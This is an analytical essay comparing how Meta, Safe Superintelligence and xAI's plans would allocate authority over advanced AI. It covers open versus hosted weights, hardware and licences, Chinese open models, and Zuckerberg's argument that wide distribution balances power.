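# Who would hold authority over advanced AI under the plans of Meta, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

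## The three companies and four questions about authority

Meta, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) and xAI are American companies that want to build artificial intelligence more capable than any person. Meta, which runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, plans to give such systems to billions of people. SSI set out to build a single safe system before selling anything. xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, says its purpose is to understand the universe. Each plan reflects a view, seldom fully stated, about who should hold authority over advanced AI. Authority over an AI system is the power to decide whether it is built, who may use it, what its goals are, and whether it is changed or shut down.

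### Superintelligence, weights, compute and alignment

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, so a program that beats every chess player but can do nothing else does not qualify. Companies often use the word more loosely. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg imagines a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence", each superhuman in one field. He illustrates "personal superintelligence" with a software agent that already plans weekend baking for him and his daughter. SSI's founders call superintelligence "within reach" on their website but do not define it. This ambiguity matters because a promise to give everyone an excellent assistant is much easier to keep, and much less alarming, than a promise to give everyone AI that could out-plan a government.

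A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training starts with more or less arbitrary numbers. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, images and practice problems. The result is a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's help. They can also retrain the model, whereas a user who only converses with it can steer it temporarily but does not normally change its weights.

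Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run a model, which means large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to power them. A laboratory with good research ideas still needs it. In July 2026, after a rare look at SSI's research, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of new hardware that would raise SSI's compute about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," said Ilya Sutskever, SSI's chief executive, in the announcement. Whoever supplies or pays for the chips therefore has some influence over what a laboratory can build, even without a seat on its board.

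Alignment means making an AI system's aims match the intended ones. An "aim" here is the kind of result that the system's behaviour tends towards across many situations, and it need not involve anything like a wish. Developers shape aims mainly in training, by rewarding some outputs over others, and also through standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything.

The definition leaves open whose intentions count, and the three companies disagree about this. Zuckerberg wants agents to share their user's goals, within legal and safety limits. In the Meta essay, he complains that an unnamed rival's model declined to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because of an objection to standardised testing. If the developer intended that refusal, the model was aligned with the developer but not with the user. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wants an AI whose main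 aim is to find the truth. SSI's founding statement treats safety as a technical problem and does not specify whose intentions a safe superintelligence would follow.

### The three developers

Musk started xAI in 2023 with a group of AI researchers. He did so partly because he disliked OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped to found, according to Condon and O'Brien (2026) in *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*. xAI's main product is the chatbot Grok. xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI with effect from 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares. SpaceX joined the stock market in June 2026. On 6 July, xAI took the name SpaceXAI, as Engadget reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), though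 the older name more clearly distinguishes the AI developer from the rocket business. The company still develops AI models, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) covered its Grok 4.5 that month in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy launched SSI on 19 June 2024. Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist, Levy had worked there with him, and Gross had been an AI executive at Apple, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*. In November 2023, Sutskever had joined three other board members in removing Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. He regretted it within days and left OpenAI in May 2024. Gross, SSI's first chief executive, left in 2025 for a new unit at Meta, and Sutskever and Levy now lead SSI.

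SSI is very small for the money it has raised. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it had over 50 employees and had raised $7 billion. A month earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that the company had released no notable model or research paper. According to Globes, an SSI investor predicted that the company's first language model would appear within days, at the start of September 2026, but no launch seems to have followed.

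Meta is by far the oldest of the three. Zuckerberg and fellow students started it as Facebook in 2004, and it did AI research for years before it talked about superintelligence. The unit that Gross joined, Meta Superintelligence Labs, dates from 2025, and Meta released a model called Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. Because Meta did not start as an AI company, it has no founding document about AI comparable to SSI's. The closest equivalent is Zuckerberg's essay, which he published 22 years after the company began, when it already had a large social media and advertising business.

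### What a founding mission can show

A company's stated mission is evidence about intended authority because its writers usually reveal who is meant to share the power when they explain what they want it for. Safe Superintelligence began with "one goal and one product". Taken literally, that means nobody outside the company uses any system before the final one, so no customers can object to the earlier systems or stop using them. Zuckerberg's promise to deliver superintelligence to everyone gives users a large role from the start. It is harder to infer intended authority from xAI's purpose of understanding the universe, because that is a goal for a system. A person could fully accept it and still not know who would run the system or who could switch it off.

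Missions also have some practical effect, because people give up other jobs for them and can complain or leave when the company drifts. But a mission binds nobody by itself, as happened at OpenAI, which Musk and Sutskever both helped to found. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that was to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Hetzner wrote that by 2024 it had effectively become a commercial enterprise, which Altman explained by the need to pay for compute. Jan Leike, who led its safety team with Sutskever, resigned and accused the company of breaking a promise to give that team 20 per cent of its compute. A nonprofit board also had formal control of OpenAI, but when it dismissed the chief executive, he was back within days. A mission stated only on a web page deserves even less trust than OpenAI's, which had a legal structure behind it.

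SSI's founding statement is openly a recruiting notice that offers engineers the chance to do their life's work and invites them to join. It says the company's investors and business model are "aligned" with the goal, but as Hetzner pointed out at the time, the founders did not explain how they would cover their costs or whether they would cap investors' returns. Zuckerberg's essay is also a policy brief, in which he asks for faster construction of data centres and fewer restrictions on training data for American open models. This doesn't make the statements insincere, but the companies had reasons to publish them whether or not they expected to keep to them.

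xAI's mission has meanwhile passed into a document written for investors. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes the SpaceX filing, in which understanding "the true nature of the universe" stands between making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". In the version of the filing carried by the news site ChainCatcher, the company still presents Grok as a truth-seeking model that grew out of Musk's wish to help humanity understand the universe. The words have survived the merger better than the founding team has. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), a shareholder group complained to the US securities regulator that the filing left out an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the deal.

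The same SpaceX prospectus sets out who will elect the directors, with Musk holding about 82 per cent of the votes. Courts can enforce shareholders' voting rights, so where a company's mission and its voting arrangement conflict, the voting arrangement is the better guide to who will prevail.

### Four questions

Authority over an AI system divides into four questions:

1. Who decides whether the system gets built?
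2. Who may use it?
3. Who sets its aims?
4. Who can change it or stop it?

The first question is who decides whether to train a model. A company's leaders usually do, within the limits of what funders will pay for and governments allow. The company can also allow different degrees of use. It can keep a model for its own staff, let the public use it through computers the company controls, or publish the weights for download.

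An AI's aims have at least two layers, which are easy to confuse. A user who asks for a week of dinner recipes sets the aim of that task, but the developer has already settled, in training, what the model will refuse, which sources it favours and how hard it tries to please. When a company promises that people will direct their own AI, readers need to ask which layer the company means.

One question covers both changing and stopping a system because both can correct a mistake after the system exists, but different people may hold the two powers. The owner of a data centre can cut the electricity to a model without being able to retrain it. If a chief executive can do both, the question becomes who can overrule the chief executive.

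This division draws on *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023), which distinguishes four goals that people describe as the "democratisation" of AI. Democratising use means that more people can work with AI systems, for instance because the systems are cheap and need no training to operate. Democratising development means that more people help to design and build them. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, and democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI, including decisions about the other three goals. These goals can conflict. For example, a public that gains a real say over AI may vote to restrict who can use it. The paper mainly warns against treating wider access as the whole of democratisation.

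That confusion is common. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of how language technology and machine learning researchers use the word, describes earlier work that defines democratisation in terms of access, using criteria such as affordability. It also cites a review of 35 articles on medical AI in which the meaning ranged from wider data access to governance. Some scholars want public participation at every stage of development. Others reply that such schemes give people little chance to contest the power of the industry that runs them.

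The four questions do not match Seger and colleagues' categories one for one. Use appears in both lists. Development bears on the first question and partly on the third, since those who build a model do much to shape its aims. Governance is too broad a category for comparing the three companies, because a firm could share one kind of decision and keep the rest, so separate questions about building, aims and stopping are more useful. No question covers profits. They affect who ends up better off, but a person can receive a share of a system's profits without having any power over it.

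Suppose that a billion people use one company's free assistant. On the second question, this is about as democratic as a technology can be. Then the company retrains the model overnight to recommend certain shops or avoid a certain political subject, which gives the assistant slightly different aims. None of the users took part in the decision. Any of them can stop using the assistant, but this does not stop the system. A parliament, by contrast, could pay for a powerful model, fix its purposes by law, keep the right to shut it down, and allow only a few hundred scientists to run it. Voters would hold more authority over that model than the billion users hold over theirs, even though hardly any voters could use it.

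## What releasing a model's weights hands over

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and retrain it, so a developer that publishes them can no longer shut the model down and loses much of its control over how people use it. But the developer still decides what to build next and keeps most of what it needs to do so.

### What a downloader can do

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own hardware for as long as they like. They don't need an account, and the developer has no record of what they ask. The developer also can't take the model back. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week somebody had posted a link to the weights on a public message board. People who saved Llama 3.1 70B can still run it, even though Meta no longer offers it through its usual download page and recommends a newer version.

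Researchers can also inspect a downloaded model. They can record its internal calculations while it produces an answer, run as many tests as their hardware allows, and repeat an experiment on the same model a year later, whereas a hosted model may have changed by then. But the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can read off from them which texts the developer used in training or why it rewarded one kind of answer over another.

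Downloaders can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, or compress it, and they can pass the result on. For example, Unsloth, an outside company, posted a compressed version of Meta's largest open model, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Downloaders can also remove safeguards built into the weights. A developer can use separate software to check requests and answers on its own service, but a downloaded copy comes without those checks. Meta therefore gave the published version of its largest open model extra safety training, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming tools.

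The developer mostly keeps what others would need to make the model again: the training data, the full training method and the compute. For example, users can download and alter Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published in August 2026, but they do not get everything used to make it (Griffin and Wagner, *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, 2026). Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Someone who wanted to repeat that process would need the larger model. Without it, they would have to wait for Meta to decide whether to make a better Glimmer next year.

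### How hosted access differs

Most people use AI models that run on the provider's computers, either through an app or through software that sends requests over the internet. The provider can keep the requests, refuse some of them, replace the model overnight, or close the account. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works this way. Meta can use the queries people send to its models unless they turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A separate system called Sentinel allows or blocks each action Muse proposes, or asks the user to approve it.

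Meta could give users privacy without giving up control of its AI. In August, Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) reported that Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its Meta AI assistant, but that Zuckerberg wanted personal agents to have a private mode that even Meta could not see into. Meta aimed to release a confidential version of Muse by the end of the year. People who used it would escape monitoring but remain under Meta's authority, because the agent would still run on Meta's machines and Meta could change it or switch it off.

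Hosted tools can also collect more than their users expect. In July 2026, people discovered that running xAI's programming tool, Grok Build, inside a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user ran it in his home directory and saw it upload his password database and private documents, Willison wrote in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026). xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete everything it had collected, but users had no way to verify the deletion.

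Even large firms risk losing access to a model that another company controls. OpenAI had planned to wind down its contract to supply models to a coding-tool company that SpaceX now owns, but agreed in December 2026 to continue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). The customer kept its access only because OpenAI, which competes with SpaceX's own Grok models, changed its mind. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot cut off access to that model in this way. It also cannot correct a dangerous fault for every user by the next morning.

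### How much hardware a model needs

Whether published weights are of any use to a person depends largely on memory. A computer has to hold all the weights while the model runs, and the amount of memory is easy to estimate:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's weights are numbers called parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

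Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 60 gigabytes, which is too much for a gaming graphics card but fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre card. At 4 bits, they take up 15 gigabytes, so a 24-gigabyte gaming card can hold the model with some room left for the conversation. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits. That would require thirteen 80-gigabyte cards, or most of the memory in a server with eight newer 141-gigabyte cards. Such a server typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

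| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | 4 | 15 GB | One gaming graphics card |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | 16 | 60 GB | One data-centre card |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | 8 | 816 GB | Two top-end desktop computers |
| A model with 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | A multi-card server |

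Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open, the large model that Unsloth compressed, runs at home on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Together the machines hold 1,024 gigabytes, which is too little for the model at 16 bits per parameter (1,632 gigabytes) but enough at 8 bits (816 gigabytes). Memory speed also matters, because a computer has to read the relevant weights from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for any one token, which is 42 gigabytes at 8 bits. A Mac Studio reads 1,200 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 0.035 seconds if the two machines work in turn. That allows up to 28 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the limit would be about 1.5 tokens a second.

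Two expensive desktop computers are enough for a programmer or a small office, but a business with a million customers needs many servers, which it usually rents. People who can't afford the hardware can pay an outside host to run the model. Meta named seven such hosts when it released Muse Spark Open. As with any hosted service, the host can see customers' requests and close their accounts, but customers can get the same model from another host.

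Retraining a model takes more hardware than running it. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for each parameter, such as the size of the latest adjustment, and needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or about 480 gigabytes for Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives eight 80-gigabyte cards as the practical minimum for adjusting the whole model on example answers. A lighter method, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged, needs only one card. At 16 bytes per parameter, retraining all of Muse Spark Open would take about 13,000 gigabytes, or more than 160 cards. Almost anyone with some technical skill can therefore change the aims of a small model, but thoroughly changing a large one requires an organisation with money.

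### Licences and the term "open source"

What a person may lawfully do with released weights depends on the licence. Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the material as long as they keep certain notices. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), its "limited commercial terms" allow many developers to use the model for free, which implies that others have to pay or ask permission.

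The Llama models also came with custom terms. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its discretion. The few companies that large include Google, Apple and other direct rivals of Meta, so Meta reserved the right to decide whether its strongest competitors could use a model it described as open to all. The clause hardly affects a start-up, even one that later grows past the limit, because the count is taken at the release date. Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms.

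Courts enforce these restrictions, so they bind a listed company much more tightly than an anonymous person. If Meta ends somebody's licence, the model on that person's computer still works. A licence therefore leaves the developer some authority over use but no direct way to stop the system.

The restrictions are also why many people object when Meta calls its models open source. In software, the term has long meant that anyone can use, study, modify and share a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, published a version for AI in October 2024. It requires the same four freedoms, and requires developers to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require the data itself, because a developer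 may be unable to share some of it, such as medical records. Some open-source advocates thought this exception conceded too much.

Llama fails the definition because its licence restricts who may use it and for what. Muse Spark Open's limits on commercial use are a problem for the same reason. Glimmer has a suitable licence, but Meta held back some of the ingredients, so the model seems to fall short on data and code. "Open weights" describes all three more accurately. The difference matters for authority because someone with only the weights can modify a finished model, whereas someone with everything the definition requires, and enough compute, could do without the developer.

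### What Meta and xAI have published

Meta introduced Llama in 2023. After the first version leaked, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use that July, and more capable versions followed. In a 2024 letter, Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a good future with AI, partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power. He also gave the business reason that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, since Meta did not depend on selling access to models.

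By July 2025, Zuckerberg's position had become more cautious. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful* (2025). The year before, he had said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make publication unsafe. Meta's business reasons were changing too. Griffin and Wagner describe how Meta, after Llama had underwhelmed the industry, hired a new research team and began to favour models that it could keep proprietary and charge for. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the first of these models on 8 April. Safety concerns and the wish to charge for models were both reasons to withhold weights, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the change.

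Meta then partly returned to releasing weights. On 10 August 2026, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, it published Glimmer, a model light enough for a personal computer, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). It also promised to publish the weights of a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", as Axios put it. Meta had launched that model with closed weights five days earlier, according to Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026).

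Meta published the Spark weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, a little over nine weeks after promising them. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta had recently launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it wanted to keep proprietary. Meta therefore kept its promise to release Spark's weights, but the public received the weights of its second-best system.

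xAI has followed a similar pattern with longer delays. It published the weights of Grok 1 in March 2024 under the Apache licence. Grok 2.5 came in August 2025, and Musk described it as the company's best model of the year before, according to Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* (2025). It has 268 billion parameters, as Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* (2025) reported, so at 16 bits it needs 536 gigabytes. The terms had become stricter. xAI wrote its own licence for Grok 2.5, which limits commercial products derived from the model, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* (2025).

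Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. That period ended in February 2026. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that when someone asked him on X that month whether xAI would open the model, he answered "Yes". The weights do not seem to have been released since. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a short summary of a Reddit discussion, describes users still waiting about a year after the original promise.

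xAI has been quicker to publish code. In January 2026, it released the recommendation algorithm that chooses posts for users of X, and in July it released the code of Grok Build, a day after the complaints about uploaded folders. Outsiders can use such code to check what a program collects or how it ranks posts, which is worth having. But they can't run Grok with it, because a model's behaviour comes from its weights.

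### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese developers now lead in open weights, at least in the combination of price and quality that businesses look for. They had already overtaken Llama by August 2025, when Beebom listed Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3.1 among the leading open models. The best recent evidence about who uses them comes from a joint investigation that two committees of the US House of Representatives began in April 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that accompanied the findings in November, says the committees examined three American firms (Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which develops the Cursor programming tool) and asked whether American policy was leaving companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

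*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reported that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Because Qwen's weights are open, Airbnb can adapt the model, run it where it likes and keep using it without Alibaba's permission.

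In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the two Republican chairmen behind the investigation see a danger in the same facts. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which took hold in American networks because it was cheap and good enough. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because people can download it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They add that whoever adopts a model also takes on some of the priorities of those who trained it, some of which ordinary tests may miss. This last point is sound in principle, because a company can retrain a model for customer service without discovering, let alone removing, everything that the original training put in.

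The chairmen's claim of dependence is weaker. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but said it could replace most of the others more easily. Nobody in Beijing can turn off the copies it already has. China's leverage comes mainly from control over future versions. According to the joint report, new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If it did, American companies would keep the models they had downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

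Three companies are too few to represent the American economy, and the chairmen wanted to persuade Congress to act. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Still, their finding that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance businesses want is awkward for Meta, because it came five weeks after the release of Muse Spark Open. The contest is closer among small models. In published scores, Glimmer beat a Qwen model of similar size on several tests of using software tools but trailed it on others, such as operating a desktop computer, where Glimmer scored 65.9 and Qwen 75.6.

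### Who owns the infrastructure

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West say they think the debate about openness should focus more on who controls the resources behind AI. They accept that open models can offer some transparency and can be reused and extended. But building a large model and running it for many customers requires compute, data, skilled labour and programming frameworks, and a handful of large companies control most of these. Publishing the weights doesn't redistribute these resources. A start-up that builds on an open model still rents servers from a cloud company, which earns money whichever model the start-up picks. The paper also describes how large firms benefit directly from openness. When outsiders improve tools and models that fit a company's own systems, the company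 can adopt the improvements without paying for the work. Firms can also use the good reputation of open source to argue for lighter regulation.

Meta's release of Muse Spark Open fits this description fairly well. Meta offered the weights for download in four places, three of which were services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The announcement on the PyTorch site noted that Meta had created PyTorch and invited the PyTorch community to see how far it could take the model. In his essay two months earlier, Zuckerberg praised open source and asked for fewer restrictions on training data. However, an independent foundation now oversees PyTorch, and the Mac Studio example involves Apple but no cloud company.

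A good reply to Widder, Whittaker and West is that controlling servers is different from controlling a model's behaviour, and open weights do redistribute control of behaviour. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, makes this argument and lists wider power to decide what behaviour is acceptable among the main benefits of open models. A developer that offers only hosted access decides for every user what the model will refuse. With published weights, a school or a newspaper can decide this for its own copy. The cloud company that rents them servers could turn them away, but this matters less when several hosts offer the same model and the customer can move the file from one to another.

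Both sides are right about different decisions. Once a model's weights are public, users can keep running it and change it without the developer's approval, and the owners of infrastructure have only the weaker power of one supplier among several. But the decision to build a model still belongs to those who can pay for training, as Widder, Whittaker and West argue. So does the decision to publish the weights, which a developer makes separately for each new model. People who dislike the aims of Muse Spark Open can train a copy to behave differently, but they have no say in what Meta trains after Muse Wonder or whether anyone outside the company ever receives the weights.

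## Meta's argument that wide distribution keeps power in balance

Meta's case for open weights is part of a larger argument that people are safest when many of them have powerful AI and can check one another. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument briefly in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and much more fully in August 2026.

### From the 2024 letter to the 2026 essay

In the letter, Zuckerberg distinguished unintended harm, such as bad medical advice, from deliberate misuse. He expected openness to reduce unintended harm because more people could inspect and test the models. He argued that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can check bad actors because they have more compute. He also doubted that American companies could keep their models from hostile states, since the weights fit on a portable drive and spies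 are good at stealing them. If American developers kept their models closed, he thought, a few big companies and foreign adversaries would end up with the best AI, and universities and small firms would go without.

By 2026, the argument was no longer mainly about weights. In the *Wall Street Journal* on 29 July, Zuckerberg proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety", as Battelle reported in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (2026). The full essay followed twelve days later. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg applies the idea to lawyers, hackers, businesses and governments, and concludes that developers should deliver superintelligence to everyone. His reasoning depends on five premises:

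1. If a few people, companies or governments hold superintelligence, everyone else will be worse off.
2. No single system can be aligned with humanity's conflicting values.
3. People and institutions with comparable systems will check one another.
4. Defenders will have more compute than attackers, and sometimes better models.
5. Once billions of people use and trust personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests.

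Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario for control of AI is that leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check them. He is objecting to private use rather than closed weights, so Meta can withhold the weights of its best model, Muse Wonder, and still meet his standard as long as customers can use it.

The dangers of concentrated power don't by themselves justify wide distribution, because someone could agree that a monopoly on superintelligence would be terrible and still think that giving it to everybody would be worse. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Meta's rival Anthropic, makes this point with a television series about dragons. In the series, one family's monopoly on dragons produces a brutal peace and a split in the family produces a ruinous civil war, but nobody suggests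 giving everyone a dragon to make people safer.

### Concentrated power and conflicting values

Zuckerberg argues against concentrating power because, historically, people who hoped an absolute power would look after them have usually been disappointed. Mike Masnick agrees in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), although he considers Zuckerberg the person most responsible for centralising the social internet.

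But the worst historical cases involved rulers whom nobody could remove. Societies also leave some important powers with a few people, such as judges, central bankers and the custodians of nuclear weapons, and wouldn't be safer if everyone had them. Whether somebody else can overrule or dismiss the people who hold power matters more than how many of them there are. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that dismissal works because officials depend on other people. A president who refuses to leave office needs soldiers, clerks and engineers to cooperate. If a superintelligent system did their work, he might not need them. The premise is therefore much stronger for anyone who could use the system to escape removal than for an institution that others can still shut down.

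Zuckerberg argues that any single superintelligence would have to rank some people's values above others', so it couldn't be benevolent to everyone. People do want incompatible things, and engineering can't satisfy both sides of a dispute over abortion. But his argument only rules out a system that has to settle such disputes itself. A more limited system could enforce procedures the parties had already agreed on. For example, it might count votes, check that laboratories keep to limits on training, and block the release of dangerous pathogens, without having to judge how anyone should live.

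Zuckerberg could answer that procedures aren't neutral either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options without regard to how people rank the others, and not let one person always decide. Somebody also has to choose who votes and what they vote on.

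All of this is also true of elections and courts, though, and Zuckerberg's model of a balance of power is democratic institutions. People with conflicting values can live under common rules because they can argue about the rules and change them. I worry more that a superintelligent referee, or whoever maintained it, might exceed its authority when nobody was strong enough to intervene, a problem that would remain even if everyone shared the same values.

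Meta's own plan also includes common rules. Every personal agent is to respect "important legal and safety boundaries", and somebody has to set those boundaries for billions of people. People would still have conflicts even if their agents represented them faithfully, as when two neighbours disagree about a fence. Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, argues that climate change, pandemics and war require collective judgement, which more powerful private assistants can't supply.

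### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg's main example of people checking one another is a lawsuit. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, courts would decide cases more fairly than they do today, when one side often has better lawyers.

Suppose a landlord tries to evict a tenant, and each has the same AI lawyer with the same compute. Both lawyers find every relevant precedent and every weakness in the other side's case. Neither side can win through better preparation, so the result depends more on the facts and the law. The landlord may still hold documents that the tenant has never seen, and judges may struggle with the volume of excellent filings, but equal access to AI roughly balances the two sides, as Zuckerberg intends.

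Wide distribution balances power less well under the plan in Meta's essay. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg says this would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. He doesn't specify the rules, so this example assumes a common design in which the highest bidders win and pay the highest losing bid. A landlord and a tenant are opponents in a court case. Each has one free unit of compute, and Meta has 19 more for sale. The landlord owns 500 flats and wants a favourable precedent, so he bids $100 a unit for all 19. A software firm bids $40, and the tenant can afford $10. The landlord gets all 19 units at $40 each, for a total of $760, and goes to court with 20 times the tenant's compute.

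The auction has done what Zuckerberg promised. The compute went to the bidder willing to pay the most, and the landlord paid much less than his maximum. But a bid reflects how much money someone has as well as how much they want something. The tenant may care far more about keeping her home than the landlord cares about the precedent. Brandtzaeg likewise objects that auctions allocate by purchasing power rather than need.

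How much the extra compute helps depends on how quickly its benefits diminish. Economists often model contests such as lawsuits by making each side's chance of winning proportional to its effort raised to some power r. If the merits are evenly balanced, then:

landlord's chance of winning = 20^r ÷ (20^r + 1)

The landlord wins 95 per cent of the time if r is 1, 82 per cent if r is 0.5, and only 57 per cent if r is 0.1. Nobody knows the right value of r for superintelligent lawyers. It is probably low for a dispute about a two-page lease, where even a modest system soon finds every argument worth making. It could be much higher in a case with millions of documents, or where one side can exhaust the other with motions.

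The best defence of Meta's plan is that it could improve on the present. Americans generally have no right to a free lawyer in civil cases, and many tenants face eviction without one. A free AI lawyer that met deadlines and raised the right defences would help them a great deal, even if the landlord had a better one. Wide distribution could therefore make nearly everyone better off without giving them equal power. To equalise power as well, a court could cap the compute each side uses, or the state could pay for the poorer side's share. Both remedies need a public authority that can override the auction.

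Zuckerberg's claim that markets will be more dynamic if every business has superintelligence faces the same difficulty, because a large company can outbid a small one for compute. In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not (yet) for everyone*, Brendan Luyt, who teaches information studies in Singapore, also questions the assumption that "everyone" is a population to whom a company can simply provide access.

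### Cyberattacks with open models

Wide distribution also gives AI to people who want to do harm. In their 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that analysts should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older tools. Their method has six steps: identifying a specific threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence of what open models add, assessing how easily people can defend against the added risk, and stating the remaining uncertainties. They applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found that many had skipped steps and that the evidence was mostly insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

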